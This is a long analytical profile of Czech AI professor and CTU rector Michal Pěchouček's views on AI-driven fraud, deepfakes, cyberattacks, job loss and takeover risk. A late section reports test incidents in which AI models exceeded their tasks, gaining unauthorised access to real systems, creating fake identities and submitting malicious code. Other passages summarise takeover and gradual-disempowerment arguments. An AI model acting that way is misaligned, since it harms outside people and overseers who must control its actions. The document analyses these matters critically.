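# Michal Pěchouček on AI risks, ChatGPT and regulation

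## Pěchouček's career and his comments before ChatGPT

Michal Pěchouček is a Czech professor of artificial intelligence who became rector of the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU) in February 2026. He founded the university's AI Center in 2001 and started several companies with his doctoral students. From 2019 to 2024 he was chief technology officer (CTO), first of the antivirus company Avast and then of Gen, the larger company formed when Avast merged with an American rival. Czech newspapers, magazines and radio stations often ask him how AI will affect online security and work, whether people will keep making their own decisions, and how governments should respond.

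Journalists come to him because he has built AI technology and also worries about it. In a July 2026 interview that CTU (2026) posted in English, the magazine E15 presented him as someone who knows AI in theory and in practice but, unlike the technology prophets of California, sees it mainly as a new type of threat. Hrot, another Czech magazine, had introduced him similarly in May, in an interview that CTU (2026) also translated. Its introduction covered the research centre, the start-ups and Avast, and then his view of the dangers.

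Much of what he has said since late 2022 concerns ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released that November. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce and classify language. Two older terms, phishing and deepfake, also recur in his comments. Phishing is the use of messages or websites that pose as a trusted party to obtain passwords, money or access. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, sound or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not.

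### From research to the antivirus business

Pěchouček has worked at CTU since 1998. His field is multi-agent systems, in which many programs pursue their own tasks and must coordinate. In *Michal Pěchouček, CTO of Avast*, a 2021 interview on the Modern CTO podcast, he recalled that his professors in Edinburgh had taught him AI would never drive a car or win at poker. He told the story to illustrate how he had learned more from practising AI than from studying it.

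Pěchouček and his colleagues built Cognitive Security, the company most relevant to his later commentary, in 2008. Its software looked for anomalies in the traffic on a customer's network by combining the results of several machine-learning models, a method called an ensemble. It was meant to catch advanced persistent threats, intruders who settle in a network and stay hidden. By his account, most people then regarded AI in security as smoke and mirrors. The American network company Cisco bought the firm in 2013, and he worked at Cisco until 2016, according to the CV that CTU (2025) published during the rector's election. A second company, Blindspot Solutions, made AI for industry, and the Adastra Group bought it in 2017. By the time he joined Avast, he had therefore already sold a business based on the idea that machine learning catches attackers whom people miss. That experience gives his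 remarks on cyberattacks authority, and it also suggests that he was likely to favour machine learning as a remedy.

Pěchouček became CTO of Avast on 1 September 2019. CTU (2019) announced that he would keep his professorship and continue to run the AI Center, that three fellow AI scientists would join Avast with him while still teaching one day a week, and that he had set up a joint AI and cybersecurity laboratory at CTU with Avast's money. He held both university and company roles for the next five years, so newspapers could accurately call him either a professor or a company executive.

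In 2022 Avast merged with NortonLifeLock to form Gen, which Fortune (2025) described as serving nearly 500 million users. Pěchouček became Gen's CTO. He left in 2024 according to his CV, which is consistent with the E15 interview, where his departure is dated to "the year before last". He therefore made his first comments on ChatGPT while his employer was selling consumers protection against online fraud.

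A security company does better when people fear fraud, so this interest deserves attention whenever Pěchouček describes the threat, though it doesn't settle whether he was right. Such a company also sees more attacks than almost anybody else. The journalist Rob Scammell, who interviewed him for the website Verdict during the Covid-19 pandemic, cited Avast's claim to stop 1.5 billion attacks a month, but Avast did the counting and chose what to count as an attack. Such figures deserve more trust when someone outside the industry reports the same trend.

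CXOTalk's *Michal Pechoucek*, a biography from his years at Gen, lists him as a partner in a venture capital firm specialising in cybersecurity and a board member of several AI start-ups and the Czech daily *Deník N*.

### What changes when a rector speaks

CTU's Academic Senate elected Pěchouček rector on 22 October 2025. He won in the first round with 28 votes, ahead of a vice-rector and the dean of electrical engineering. His term runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2030. CTU (2025) reported that on the day of the vote he named the innovative use of AI as one of the basic conditions for the university's success. In his election programme, *Vision for CTU for 2026-2030* (Pěchouček, 2025), he also promised to secure substantial money and lasting economic independence.

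Part of that money and influence is to come from business. Hronová (2026) reported in the daily *Hospodářské noviny* (*Průša, Kijonková, Vlček a další*) that some Czech academics worry about companies having too much say in universities, while the new rector wants the two as closely connected as possible. He has assembled an industrial council to help, which includes Ondřej Vlček, the former Avast chief who recruited him to the company. Brejlová, in *ČVUT chce být českým Stanfordem*, describes a plan to train company founders rather than employees, even if some drop out to run their firms.

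As rector of a technical university, Pěchouček has different interests from Avast's. He gains if the public believes that AI will change everything and that education is the answer, but he loses applicants if people conclude that AI will do the jobs he trains them for. He told E15 that he expects fewer people to want to study computer science. In the same interview, he said he returned to academia because he had gradually come to think that work with people does more for society's resilience than reliance on technology. This belief is convenient for a rector, as belief in automated defence was for an antivirus executive, but he held part of it before he became rector. In 2021, while still at Avast, he wanted to "bring humans back in the loop" and make users share responsibility for their own security.

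### How good the record is

Most of the evidence for the years before ChatGPT comes from two long interviews. One is an episode of the Modern CTO podcast, which has a full transcript and which Lamb-Hall (2021), in *Meet the “Modern CTO” Michal Pechoucek*, dates to September 2021. The other, Security Boulevard's *Avast CTO Michal Pechoucek Says AI Can Broaden Our View*, is a question-and-answer interview from October 2019 that first ran on Avast's own blog. Both give his answers at length and in English, so they can be quoted. They still need some care, because an interviewer for a company's blog is unlikely to press its new CTO very hard, and the podcast transcript has errors (his teachers' prediction that AI would never win "in golf" must have been about the board game Go).

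Pěchouček spoke with the former chess champion Garry Kasparov at the DLD conference in Munich on 20 January 2020. Avast (2020) announced that the talk would cover which jobs machines are taking from people and what advantages people will keep over algorithms. Kasparov was to address these questions, with Pěchouček as his partner in conversation. Kasparov was then Avast's "security ambassador", so both speakers had ties to the company. The organisers' summary, in DLD's *Michal Pěchouček*, gives Kasparov's opinions and none of Pěchouček's. The event shows that Pěchouček was discussing AI and jobs in public by early 2020, but not what he thought about them.

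Most of the later interviews are in Czech, and many are behind paywalls or were broadcast on the radio, with only a short written summary. The summary of the Czech Radio interview *Matematika je pod brutálním útokem AI* ("Mathematics is under brutal attack from AI"; Český rozhlas, 2026) quotes two sentences, in which he says that one AI will to some extent be checking assignments written by another and that this is a little dystopian. Such a summary is good evidence that he holds a view, but not of how strongly he holds it or why.

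CTU's English versions of his press interviews are rough and read like machine translations. In the E15 interview, a sentence about teaching mathematics breaks off and runs into one about his first hundred days as rector, then into a quotation from an economist at another university. The translations are good enough for the gist, but exact wording should be checked against the Czech original. His recollections call for further caution, because what he told E15 in 2026 about his statements on AI around 2010 shows how he now sees his past, not necessarily what he said then.

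Finally, Pěchouček has written or co-written more than 400 scientific papers. Papers give fuller reasoning than any interview and have usually been reviewed by other scientists. But when a paper has several authors, it reflects what all of them agreed to publish, so no single sentence can safely be attributed to him.

### What he hoped for and feared, 2019–2021

In October 2019 Pěchouček called AI both the biggest threat and the biggest opportunity for cybersecurity. The threat he described came from prediction and had little to do with hacking, and he quickly set aside the robots seen in films. He argued that a recommendation system learns what a person has clicked on and offers more of the same. The person enjoys this and stays, so they meet fewer opposing ideas and get worse at thinking critically. He extended the argument to elections, saying that once an electorate has split into two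 hostile halves of about equal size, whoever can manipulate a few small groups of voters can decide the result.

The last step is sound, because a small shift is enough to decide a tied contest. The earlier steps are empirical claims about how recommendations affect people, and he cited no study for them.

In 2019 he hoped the same technology could be used for the opposite purpose. He said AI could learn to show people opposing views that have merit, much as security software looks for weaknesses in a system. In his talk with Scammell some months later, he hoped AI would help predict pandemics. He had lived through several "AI winters", periods when interest and funding dried up, and he insisted that AI was disruptive and not hype.

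He held people mainly responsible for echo chambers. "Nothing is a failure of technology," he told the Avast blog. He said users had fallen into a trap of convenience and should give up some convenience for anonymity and curiosity, with companies supplying the tools and guidance. He did not call for new laws in that interview or in the 2021 podcast. He also called privacy a human right. At the time, Avast was selling its customers' browsing records through a subsidiary called Jumpshot. It closed Jumpshot in January 2020, and in 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission made Avast pay $16.5 million over the practice. Pěchouček had been in his job for a month when he gave the interview, which did not cover the data sales.

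By September 2021 he was talking much more about attackers. He argued in the podcast that automated attacks need little beyond computing power, so they can multiply without more criminals, while human analysts cannot multiply in the same way. He concluded that defenders who rely on people to stop machine-made attacks must eventually lose, and that they should automate as much as they can and keep human skill for attacks that humans craft. This argument holds only if each attack creates new work for the defender. A single rule can stop a million copies of one virus, so the argument applies when software can make every copy different.

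He did not want the analysts gone. His measure of success, he said, was how many times more effective AI could make each of them, and he spoke of a hundredfold. That was a view about security and not about work in general: in the same podcast he described the aim of AgentFly, his air-traffic company, as getting rid of traffic controllers, and called take-off and landing fully automatable. (AgentFly ended up simulating air traffic for the US aviation authority, and he conceded that people still largely ran the real thing.)

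To stay in control, analysts had to understand the software's decisions, and for this Pěchouček relied on explainability, meaning methods that show why a model produced a given result. Avast's analysts already wrote their detection patterns in a language called YARA, so the AI team made its models express their results in YARA too, and analysts could read a model's rules as they would a colleague's. He thought defenders also had to harden the models against what researchers call adversarial machine learning. Attackers had begun to compute samples that would evade a classifier, much as a few marks on a traffic sign can fool a self-driving car, and to feed misleading data into its training. A year earlier, Pěchouček, who himself worked between science and industry, had argued in an Avast press release that only the two together could produce such defences (Gen Digital, 2020).

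Pěchouček said on the podcast that attacking machines had become boring and that attackers now targeted people. He claimed that 90 percent of attacks relied on human error, but gave no source. To write a phishing email that a particular person would trust, he said, an attacker needed that person's inbox and a good machine-learning system. He said this fourteen months before ChatGPT came out, and he was right that machines would write phishing emails. However, he expected them to use private data that people disclose and share, and he didn't mention chatbots or deepfakes.

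For thirty years, security firms had advertised that customers need not worry. He called this a foundational mistake, because people who think they are covered stop paying attention. As a remedy, he wanted a "cybersecurity Fitbit" that would show users how safely they behave online, along with protection tailored to each person's habits. He did not hide the commercial side of this criticism, which is that products nobody thinks about are hard to sell. The plan is in some tension with his 2019 call for people to live more anonymously, because tailored protection requires a company to know which sites its customers visit and what they click on. He said such protection was possible because Avast had this data.

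Near the end of the podcast, Pěchouček said brain implants would never win approval, but American regulators cleared Elon Musk's company Neuralink for human trials in 2023. He had brought implants up mainly to dismiss them, because he thought a person could be "hacked" without one. He most wanted to work with his doctoral students on a "cognitive antivirus".

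## AI in fraud, deepfakes and cyberattacks

In 2021, Pěchouček spoke of a "cognitive antivirus" but only sketched the threat it was meant to stop. He described the threat in detail on 10 March 2023, just over three months after ChatGPT's release, in *AI and Cybersecurity*, a CXOTalk interview with Michael Krigsman.

### From devices to people

Pěchouček said in 2021 that attackers were turning from machines to people, and he later gave figures to support this. He said phishing and scams made up 70 percent of the attacks Gen saw, while classical malware, which targets computers and networks, made up only 30 percent. He calls phishing and scams cognitive attacks because they deceive a person instead of breaking into a device.

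The sample was huge, but Gen served consumers. Counting attacks also gives a scam email sent to a million people far more weight than one break-in at a hospital. Phishing and malware overlap, since a deceptive email can have malware attached. The figures are decent evidence of what ordinary people face online, but weak evidence about companies and governments.

According to Pěchouček, a successful cognitive attack needs data about the victim, such as what they read and like online, a stolen identity, and believable text. The stolen identity matters because people will open an attachment from a friend's account that they would never open from a stranger's. Criminals already had ways to get data and accounts, so language models mainly changed the writing. Fraudsters used to have to choose between sending one crude message to everybody and writing careful letters to a few, but a model can write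 a separate letter to each of a million people.

His main worry was that the letters would also improve by themselves. Advertisers often send out two versions of a message to see which gets more clicks, a method called A/B testing. He said some fraudsters already did something similar with phishing emails and might automate the whole cycle of writing, measuring and rewriting. He compared this to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a score by trial and error. Krigsman suspected he had been a target of such tests, in a series of approaches from apparently fake women that differed in one detail at a time.

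Paris (2023), a Forbes reporter who spoke to Pěchouček and Kasparov that same month, wrote that reinforcement learning was already helping scammers get more clicks. In the CXOTalk transcript, however, Pěchouček described full automation as a danger still to come. The transcript is better evidence of his view than a reporter's paraphrase.

He also expected fraud to merge with disinformation. Instead of aiming for a single click, an attacker would work on a person over a long period, for instance by steering them into an echo chamber where they are easier to deceive. He had worried about recommendations and elections in 2019, and he came to see this as a problem for security companies.

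### Why malware worried him less

Pěchouček told Krigsman that Gen's researchers had shown that ChatGPT could produce malware, but he doubted that criminals needed it. He said criminals had had scripts that write malware automatically for fifteen years, and that writing the program was a small part of their business. He thought ChatGPT's added value for them was "only limited".

This was more careful than what he had written soon after joining Avast. In late 2019, Pěchouček wrote in *From the AI arms race to adversarial AI*, published on the website TechRadar, that AI had already automated malware development and reduced the manpower an attack needs. If scripts had been doing this since about 2008, he was either counting them as AI or overstating AI's role.

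Pěchouček returned to the question with four colleagues, including Somol and Salat, in the Gen white paper *The AI Revolution of Good and Bad*, which lists him as fourth author. The paper has a 2024 copyright notice with no month, but they finished it in February 2024 or later, because it mentions a Canadian tribunal's ruling from that month against Air Canada over its chatbot's wrong advice. The listed contact is Gen's head of government affairs, which suggests that they wrote it more for policymakers than for scientists.

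They argued that attackers had made little use of powerful but expensive AI tools because cheaper methods still worked on many devices. They expected those methods to fail as people kept their systems updated and manufacturers improved security, and AI would then become "a fundamental tool for all future attacks". They thought attackers and defenders would both quickly adopt it to search for vulnerabilities, the programming errors that let an intruder in. This gives software flaws much more weight than Pěchouček had given them in March 2023, but the paper has five authors, so it is impossible to tell whose judgement this was.

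### Deepfakes and general doubt

Somol and colleagues define a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that conveys something untrue and that somebody uses maliciously, for example to mislead the public or impersonate a person. A harmless joke video of a president is therefore not a deepfake, but a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, one of their examples, is a deepfake even if it shows no people. The definition works well for assigning blame but is much less useful for detection software, which cannot examine the intentions of whoever posted a file.

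Their figures should be treated with caution. They write that one picture and about 30 seconds of audio are enough to make a deepfake video, and that the use of deepfakes more than doubled from 2022 to 2023, but they cite no source for the increase. They cite the website Home Security Heroes for the claim that 98 percent of deepfake videos online were pornographic. They also write that about 3 percent of identity fraud in 2023 used deepfake images, but their source is a press release from May of that year, so it cannot cover the whole year. Probably none of these sources counted deepfakes by the authors' definition, which requires malice.

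If the numbers are taken at face value, people used deepfakes mostly for pornography and only rarely for identity fraud. The paper's evidence of deepfake fraud consists of examples. An advertisement for a dental plan used the actor Tom Hanks's likeness without his consent. Criminals who used to impersonate a senior executive in emails demanding payment from the company's business partners had begun to appear on video calls as an avatar of that executive. These examples show that such fraud existed by early 2024, but not how common it was, and the numbers are too old to show how people use deepfakes in 2026.

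Pěchouček also feared, in Paris's paraphrase, that people might start to question the reality of everything, especially once a line of text was enough to produce a video. This harm can occur even if no fake video deceives anyone. If everybody knows that videos can be faked, a politician caught on camera can claim that the real footage is fake.

One remedy he suggested to Paris was a platform where users could verify media using encrypted metadata, the information attached to a file about its origin. Usually, a camera or publisher adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If someone later alters the picture, the check fails.

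A digital signature can show where a recording came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the scene was staged. Fraudsters will send unsigned files, so signatures protect people only if they learn to distrust files without them. They will then also distrust a genuine video that a bystander took on an old phone. Signatures would help a broadcaster prove that its footage is real, but they would be much less useful to an accountant when someone posing as the boss calls about an urgent invoice.

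### No "manipulation firewall"

At the end of the CXOTalk interview, Pěchouček said it was wrong to expect technology firms to build a "manipulation firewall", a browser tool that hides all fake news. He thought it could not be done. He also thought it would make people mentally less fit, because they would stop checking sources. And he wanted to keep the right to decide for himself which news to believe, an objection that would apply even if the software worked perfectly.

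Pěchouček said the language models that write scams can also recognise them, and Gen was studying how to use them for this. A general chatbot was not reliable enough, because a company that tells someone not to click has to be certain. Gen therefore gave the model a few examples that fitted the user's situation and checked its answers for nonsense.

Pěchouček told Paris that cognitive threats in general were "not something a firewall can be built against". That position is compatible with using protective software if the software warns and the person decides. A program can often determine whether an email comes from the bank, but whether a political article is misleading is often a matter of opinion. His objections are therefore strong for news and rather weak for fraud, where few people would object to being protected. He did not clearly separate the two.

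"It comes down to the consumer making the right decision," Pěchouček said. He advised people to check the sender's address, avoid clicking on links or downloading PDFs, never reuse passwords and share less on social media. This advice is sound against crude scams, but he also said that the best attacks come from a friend's stolen account, in which case the sender's address is correct. Somol and colleagues acknowledge that the old advice to look for bad grammar has almost reversed, now that AI writes perfect sentences. They also write that even the smartest and most educated people can be manipulated, and that this is not a personal weakness.

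Gen's experience supported this. It had built tools that explained how an app or website affected a person's privacy, but Pěchouček told Krigsman that users were not ready to act on the information. He cited no study showing that training makes people harder to deceive. Training may well help, but even in a well-trained workforce of a thousand, someone will still click on a malicious link, so a company also needs rules that limit the damage, such as requiring a second signature on large payments.

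In the same Forbes article, Kasparov agreed that the danger was people being duped, not ChatGPT hacking into home appliances, but he was much calmer about it. "It's a lazy criminal going after a lazy customer," he said, arguing that the criminal will move on if the customer improves their defences a little. This holds for burglars, who can only be in one street at a time, but it gets weaker as cyberattacks get cheaper, because a program that costs almost nothing to run can try every target.

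### Cheap attacks, expensive defence

Pěchouček's argument in a May 2026 interview for the E15 programme Flow centred on cost. According to the journalist Veronika Jonášová's summary, which the Czech Technical University (2026) posted in English, he said that attacks are cheap but defending against them is increasingly expensive. He also warned of well-planned attacks by undemocratic regimes such as North Korea.

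An invented example shows the asymmetry. A fraudster sends a million messages, and a filter stops 99.9 percent of them, so a thousand arrive. If one reader in a hundred pays €500, the fraudster earns €5,000. Now suppose that AI lets the fraudster send ten million different messages at the same cost, just by running a program for longer. The same filter lets 10,000 through. To get back to 1,000, the defender must stop 99.99 percent, missing only one fraudulent message in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000. Simply making the filter stricter would block more genuine messages too.

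The example overstates the attacker's advantage by treating the filter as the only defence. A bank can also delay a suspicious payment, however many messages got through.

In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported a reason for the asymmetry that does not depend on volume. David Chismon, one of the chief technology officers at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that attackers learn at once whether a break-in has worked, and that automated tools do well with such a clear signal. Defenders rarely get one, and their mistakes can shut down the business they are trying to protect, so a person has to weigh each step and answer for it. Chismon concluded that nobody can yet rely on AI agents for defence. This supports what Pěchouček said in May 2026 but casts some doubt on his 2021 advice that defenders automate as much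 as they could.

Defenders may be short of people. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reported on 1 December that some firms were struggling to keep up with a rise in attacks that they attributed to AI, though not all agreed.

The warning about North Korea also has some support. According to HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*, the NCSC lists the country with China, Russia and Iran among the states that use language models to deceive people and to look for software flaws. Kasparov told Forbes in 2023 that the United States had little to fear from state-controlled adversaries in cyber warfare, because free people in free markets would always have the upper hand, but he gave no evidence for this.

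Jonášová also reported Pěchouček's warning that systems like Mythos can find weaknesses in any network on their own. Mythos is a model the American company Anthropic introduced in April 2026. In June, the Czech cyber security agency NÚKIB described it in *Nové AI frontier modely významně navyšují schopnost autonomně detekovat a zneužívat zranitelnosti* (2026) as far more effective than older language models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, including unknown ones, and called misuse by attackers a matter of time. The claim about "any network" goes further than NÚKIB's assessment, and the phrase may be the journalist's. The claim looked less exaggerated by December, when two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute had built, one with no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

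### "Now it is happening"

In the E15 interview that the Czech Technical University (2026) posted on 3 July, Pěchouček said he had long warned that AI would one day be able to carry out a cyberattack by itself, and that this was now happening. The published text contains no example.

Little in the public record that week would have supplied one. NÚKIB (2026) recorded 44 incidents in Czechia in the second quarter, the lowest number in a year, mainly because pro-Russian activists had stopped flooding websites with traffic. The count does not show whether attackers used AI. As late as 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

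The best evidence that AI can commit an attack came out after he spoke. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers four such incidents. The earliest of them dates from January 2026 and was the last that the company found. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The usual safeguards against hacking were switched off, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

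A separate British test is harder to blame on a wrong setting, because the AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model Mythos 5 internet access. The institute asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that it created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Pěchouček had described false identity as a tool of human fraudsters, but in this case the model used it without a fraudster directing it.

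In all these cases people had asked the models to hack something, but nobody had asked them to attack outsiders. The British test contradicts Kasparov's 2023 remark that AI is a tool that "does what we tell it to do". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

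Pěchouček wrote in 2019 that criminals would use AI. During the pandemic he told Scammell that attackers were taking up AI as eagerly as defenders, and in 2021 he argued that machine-made attacks would overwhelm human analysts. In 2023 he described a fraud that could run and improve without human labour, and in 2024 he and his co-authors predicted that AI would be a basic part of all attacks. In each case, though, a criminal chose the target and started the system, and none of these texts describes a model attacking someone its operators never chose. His claim of July 2026 is fair if "commit" means carrying out an attack that a person ordered, but it overstates his earlier warnings if it means more.

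Attacks that people directed AI to carry out increased that autumn. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reported on 24 November that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked for a way in, and the AI agent found and used one within 90 minutes.

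This supports Pěchouček's point about cost. It fits less well with his emphasis on cognitive attacks in 2023, because these attacks exploit flaws in computer systems without needing to deceive anyone. The NCSC did not compare the two kinds of attack, so this does not show that cognitive attacks have declined, but the malware side of his 70/30 split now deserves more worry than he gave it then.

The 2024 white paper's forecast was more accurate, though its reasoning turned out to be wrong. It predicted that attackers would adopt AI once the easy targets had disappeared. Those targets are still there, and none of the weaknesses the NCSC saw was new, but the price of AI fell enough to make it worth using on them.

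These attacks also need a different remedy, because good judgement about emails does not repair a server. The NCSC officials wrote that organisations could prevent nearly everything the officials had seen by following established security practice. This is close to Kasparov's advice to step up one's defences a little, except that the attackers no longer have to move on. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attacks are easy to detect for now, because the tools try so many things at once, but the officials warned that this may change if the tools' makers start to care about stealth.

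## Human autonomy, work and the fear of an AI takeover

In nearly every attack Pěchouček has warned about, a person gives the order and AI carries it out. He sees the wider dangers of AI in much the same way. In May 2026, Goldbergerová (2026) reported in Hrot that he did not fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity against its will. He said the biggest danger was that people would gradually lose the ability to make their own decisions.

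### Why he does not fear a takeover

He gave a reason in the E15 interview that the Czech Technical University posted in July. He said that when people asked him whether AI could destroy humanity, he always answered no, because humanity could manage that by itself. He remembered saying this around 2010 and adding that new viruses, major wars and dangerous dictators would come before AI had properly developed, and would affect its development. He said all of that had happened. No interview from that time has come to light to confirm his recollection. The prediction would also have been a safe one in 2010, a year with a swine flu pandemic and a war in Afghanistan.

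Even if he did say it, the order of disasters matters only if an early one prevents a later one, and the pandemic and the war did not stop AI development. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, while the pandemic was still going on. Wars may even speed up AI development, because armies fund it. Someone who worried about an AI takeover in 2010 could accept everything Pěchouček says about viruses and dictators and still worry about it.

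He was more careful in June, when he spoke to the Czech car industry's association. In AutoSAP's interview *How a cathedral is built according to Michal Pěchouček, Rector of CTU* (2026), which CTU also posted, he expected people to do harm by misusing AI but did not believe that AI itself would want to hurt anyone, at least for now. He also cited the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI might one day rebel, and said this could not be ruled out.

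That "for now" fits poorly with two other things he said in the same months. He told TV Noe (2026), a Czech Christian television station, that scientists do study the ethics and safety of AI, but the impact of their research lags behind AI's rapid development. He told E15 that progress in AI would be "unstoppable", in CTU's translation, unless shocks such as wars interfered. If AI keeps getting more capable while safety research keeps falling behind, whatever makes a revolt unlikely today may not last, and he has not said how long he expects it to.

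People who take loss of control seriously don't think AI would need a wish to rebel either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American researchers who want to halt the development of superhuman AI, make the case most starkly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train a model until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its goals into it directly, and many different goals can produce such behaviour in training. A system far more capable than people could then pursue a goal nobody chose, and it would treat people only as a resource or an obstacle.

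The British test of Mythos 5 was a very small case of this, since nothing suggests that the model was hostile to the outsiders it harmed. The harm fits neither of Pěchouček's categories, misuse by people and hostility by AI. It was still far from a takeover, because people found out and could respond. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a system so far ahead that nobody can correct it after its first serious mistake.

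Researchers disagree widely about how likely that is. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. On that estimate, Pěchouček is right to expect a different outcome, but 5 percent is a high chance of something so severe.

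### Losing control without a revolt

Pěchouček presents the loss of autonomy as an alternative to a takeover. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, and his colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a slow loss of influence could have much the same result. Governments and companies look after people partly because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI does more of the work, this dependence weakens, and a strike or a refusal to pay taxes loses its force. This can happen without any system rebelling, and each employer who replaces office staff with software or official who lets a model draft a decision may be acting sensibly. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent, because people who no longer matter to the economy would struggle to regain their influence through politics.

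People go along with every step of this gradual shift, so it is not strictly a takeover. But it makes a sudden takeover easier, because a population used to letting AI decide would notice one late.

The argument also suggests a limit to Pěchouček's remedies. By autonomy he means thinking for oneself, and he wants people to resist algorithmic manipulation, the steering of what they see, choose or believe through personalised recommendations and messages. In the Flow interview that the Czech Technical University summarised in May, he called mathematics the best medicine against it and also recommended reading. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with people's influence over events, which people may lose if no employer needs them, even if their judgement is sound.

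Their argument also has a weakness. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments still court them because they vote. Nobody has yet had to find out whether votes would keep that influence in a country where hardly anybody works.

Pěchouček has not said how to measure the loss he fears, which is easy to confuse with ordinary delegation. A driver who lets a navigation app choose the route gives up a skill but still decides where to go. His worry is justified if people also let software choose the destination without noticing. Researchers could test this by asking regular users of AI to make decisions without it, and repeating the test over several years. He would be wrong if their unaided choices stayed as good and as varied as before.

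Jiří Matas, who works on machine perception at CTU, has a related fear. According to the University of West Bohemia's list of recordings, he suggested that the biggest risk was AI creating a world so comfortable that people would not want to leave it. This resembles the "trap of convenience" that Pěchouček described in 2019. Such a world is also harder to object to than manipulation, because people living in it would say they had chosen it.

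### Chatbots as therapists

People already turn to AI for something as personal as therapy. Pěchouček told E15 that society trains far too few psychologists and that fewer people would substitute AI for them if there were more. He expects demand for psychologists to far exceed demand for software engineers.

In the AutoSAP interview, Pěchouček said that before giving ChatGPT to his children, he would like to be sure it would never tell them to jump under a train. Kitson (2026) reported a less drastic harm in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*. American researchers had interviewed parents whose children were convinced that a person was inside the computer or phone. Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that AI was affecting how children learn to tell people from objects, and the researchers spoke of a "pretend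 empathy". The parents' accounts show that some children believe this, but not how many.

Training more psychologists would help people who turn to a chatbot because they cannot get an appointment. It would do less for those who prefer a chatbot because it is free, available at night and never looks shocked. The forecast also seems to conflict with Pěchouček's definition of today's AI, in the same E15 interview, as a set of technologies able to replace human communication skills, since talking is most of what a therapist does. If he is right about the technology, psychologists will keep their work only if patients insist on a human being or the law requires one. Pěchouček also discussed with Jiří Burýšek on Czech Radio why people trust chatbots and how AI is changing the way people communicate with each other.

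### Five years to see the direction

UWB lists two podcasts from 2024 on which Pěchouček discussed AI. On Crunch in May, he talked about the speed of AI development and its effects on areas such as education. In an August interview with Čestmír Strakatý, he discussed when a major breakthrough would come and whether people expected too much of AI.

By 2026 he was warning instead against underestimating AI. He told E15 that he expected big changes within five years, and that anyone who still doubted AI's effect on work and daily life would be convinced in five to ten. He called this a personal feeling, and more likely an understatement than an exaggeration. In the Flow interview he went further, saying the next five years would decide the stability of all of Western society.

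A forecast of "big changes" is hard to prove wrong. A number would make it testable, for instance that by mid-2031 Czech companies will employ a fifth fewer programmers than in 2026 while employment elsewhere holds steady. Pěchouček's claim that progress is unstoppable is also hard to test, because he exempts outside shocks and there are always some. A long stall in AI while money, chips and electricity remained plentiful would fairly count against it. He has lived through several AI winters, so he knows that such stalls happen.

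In the CTU version of the AutoSAP interview, he also admits that he was wrong to believe, ten years earlier, that self-driving cars would be commonplace within a decade. He still considers the technical problem more or less solved and blames the lack of an economic climate in which companies could use the technology. Since he was wrong about what people would do with the technology, there is good reason to separate that question from what AI can do when judging his five-year forecast, which depends on both.

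### Who loses work, and who stays

According to a summary of the Flow interview by the Czech Technical University (CTU), programmers, lawyers and bank analysts will suffer most. The lost tax revenue is one reason Pěchouček wants a debate on taxing AI. In April he told Czech Television, in an interview that CTU (2026) translated, that unemployment among American science and technology graduates was the first sign of the shift. In June he said that half of American software engineering graduates were already unemployed.

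That figure is almost certainly wrong. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported in 2025 that unemployment was 6.1 percent among recent computer science graduates and 7.5 percent among recent computer engineering graduates. The data come from a 2023 survey and predate the newest AI models, but unemployment would have had to rise about sevenfold in three years to reach 50 percent. He may have meant graduates without a job in their field, or the translation may have distorted what he said.

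The direction he describes has better support. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues studied the payroll records of millions of American workers. They found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. They compared workers within the same firms, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that firms hiring programmers were doing badly. The study supports him on programmers more than on lawyers or bank analysts, and it concerns people starting their careers more than the established middle class.

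The Czech fiscal council, Národní rozpočtová rada, takes a milder view on its blog. It argues that technology usually destroys an old way of organising work and frees people's time for other tasks. The council accepts that AI will be harder to absorb than earlier waves of technology because it affects administrative, analytical and creative jobs, and that history doesn't comfort people whose qualifications have lost their value. Pěchouček and the council could both be right if new jobs appear but go to people other than those who lost their old ones.

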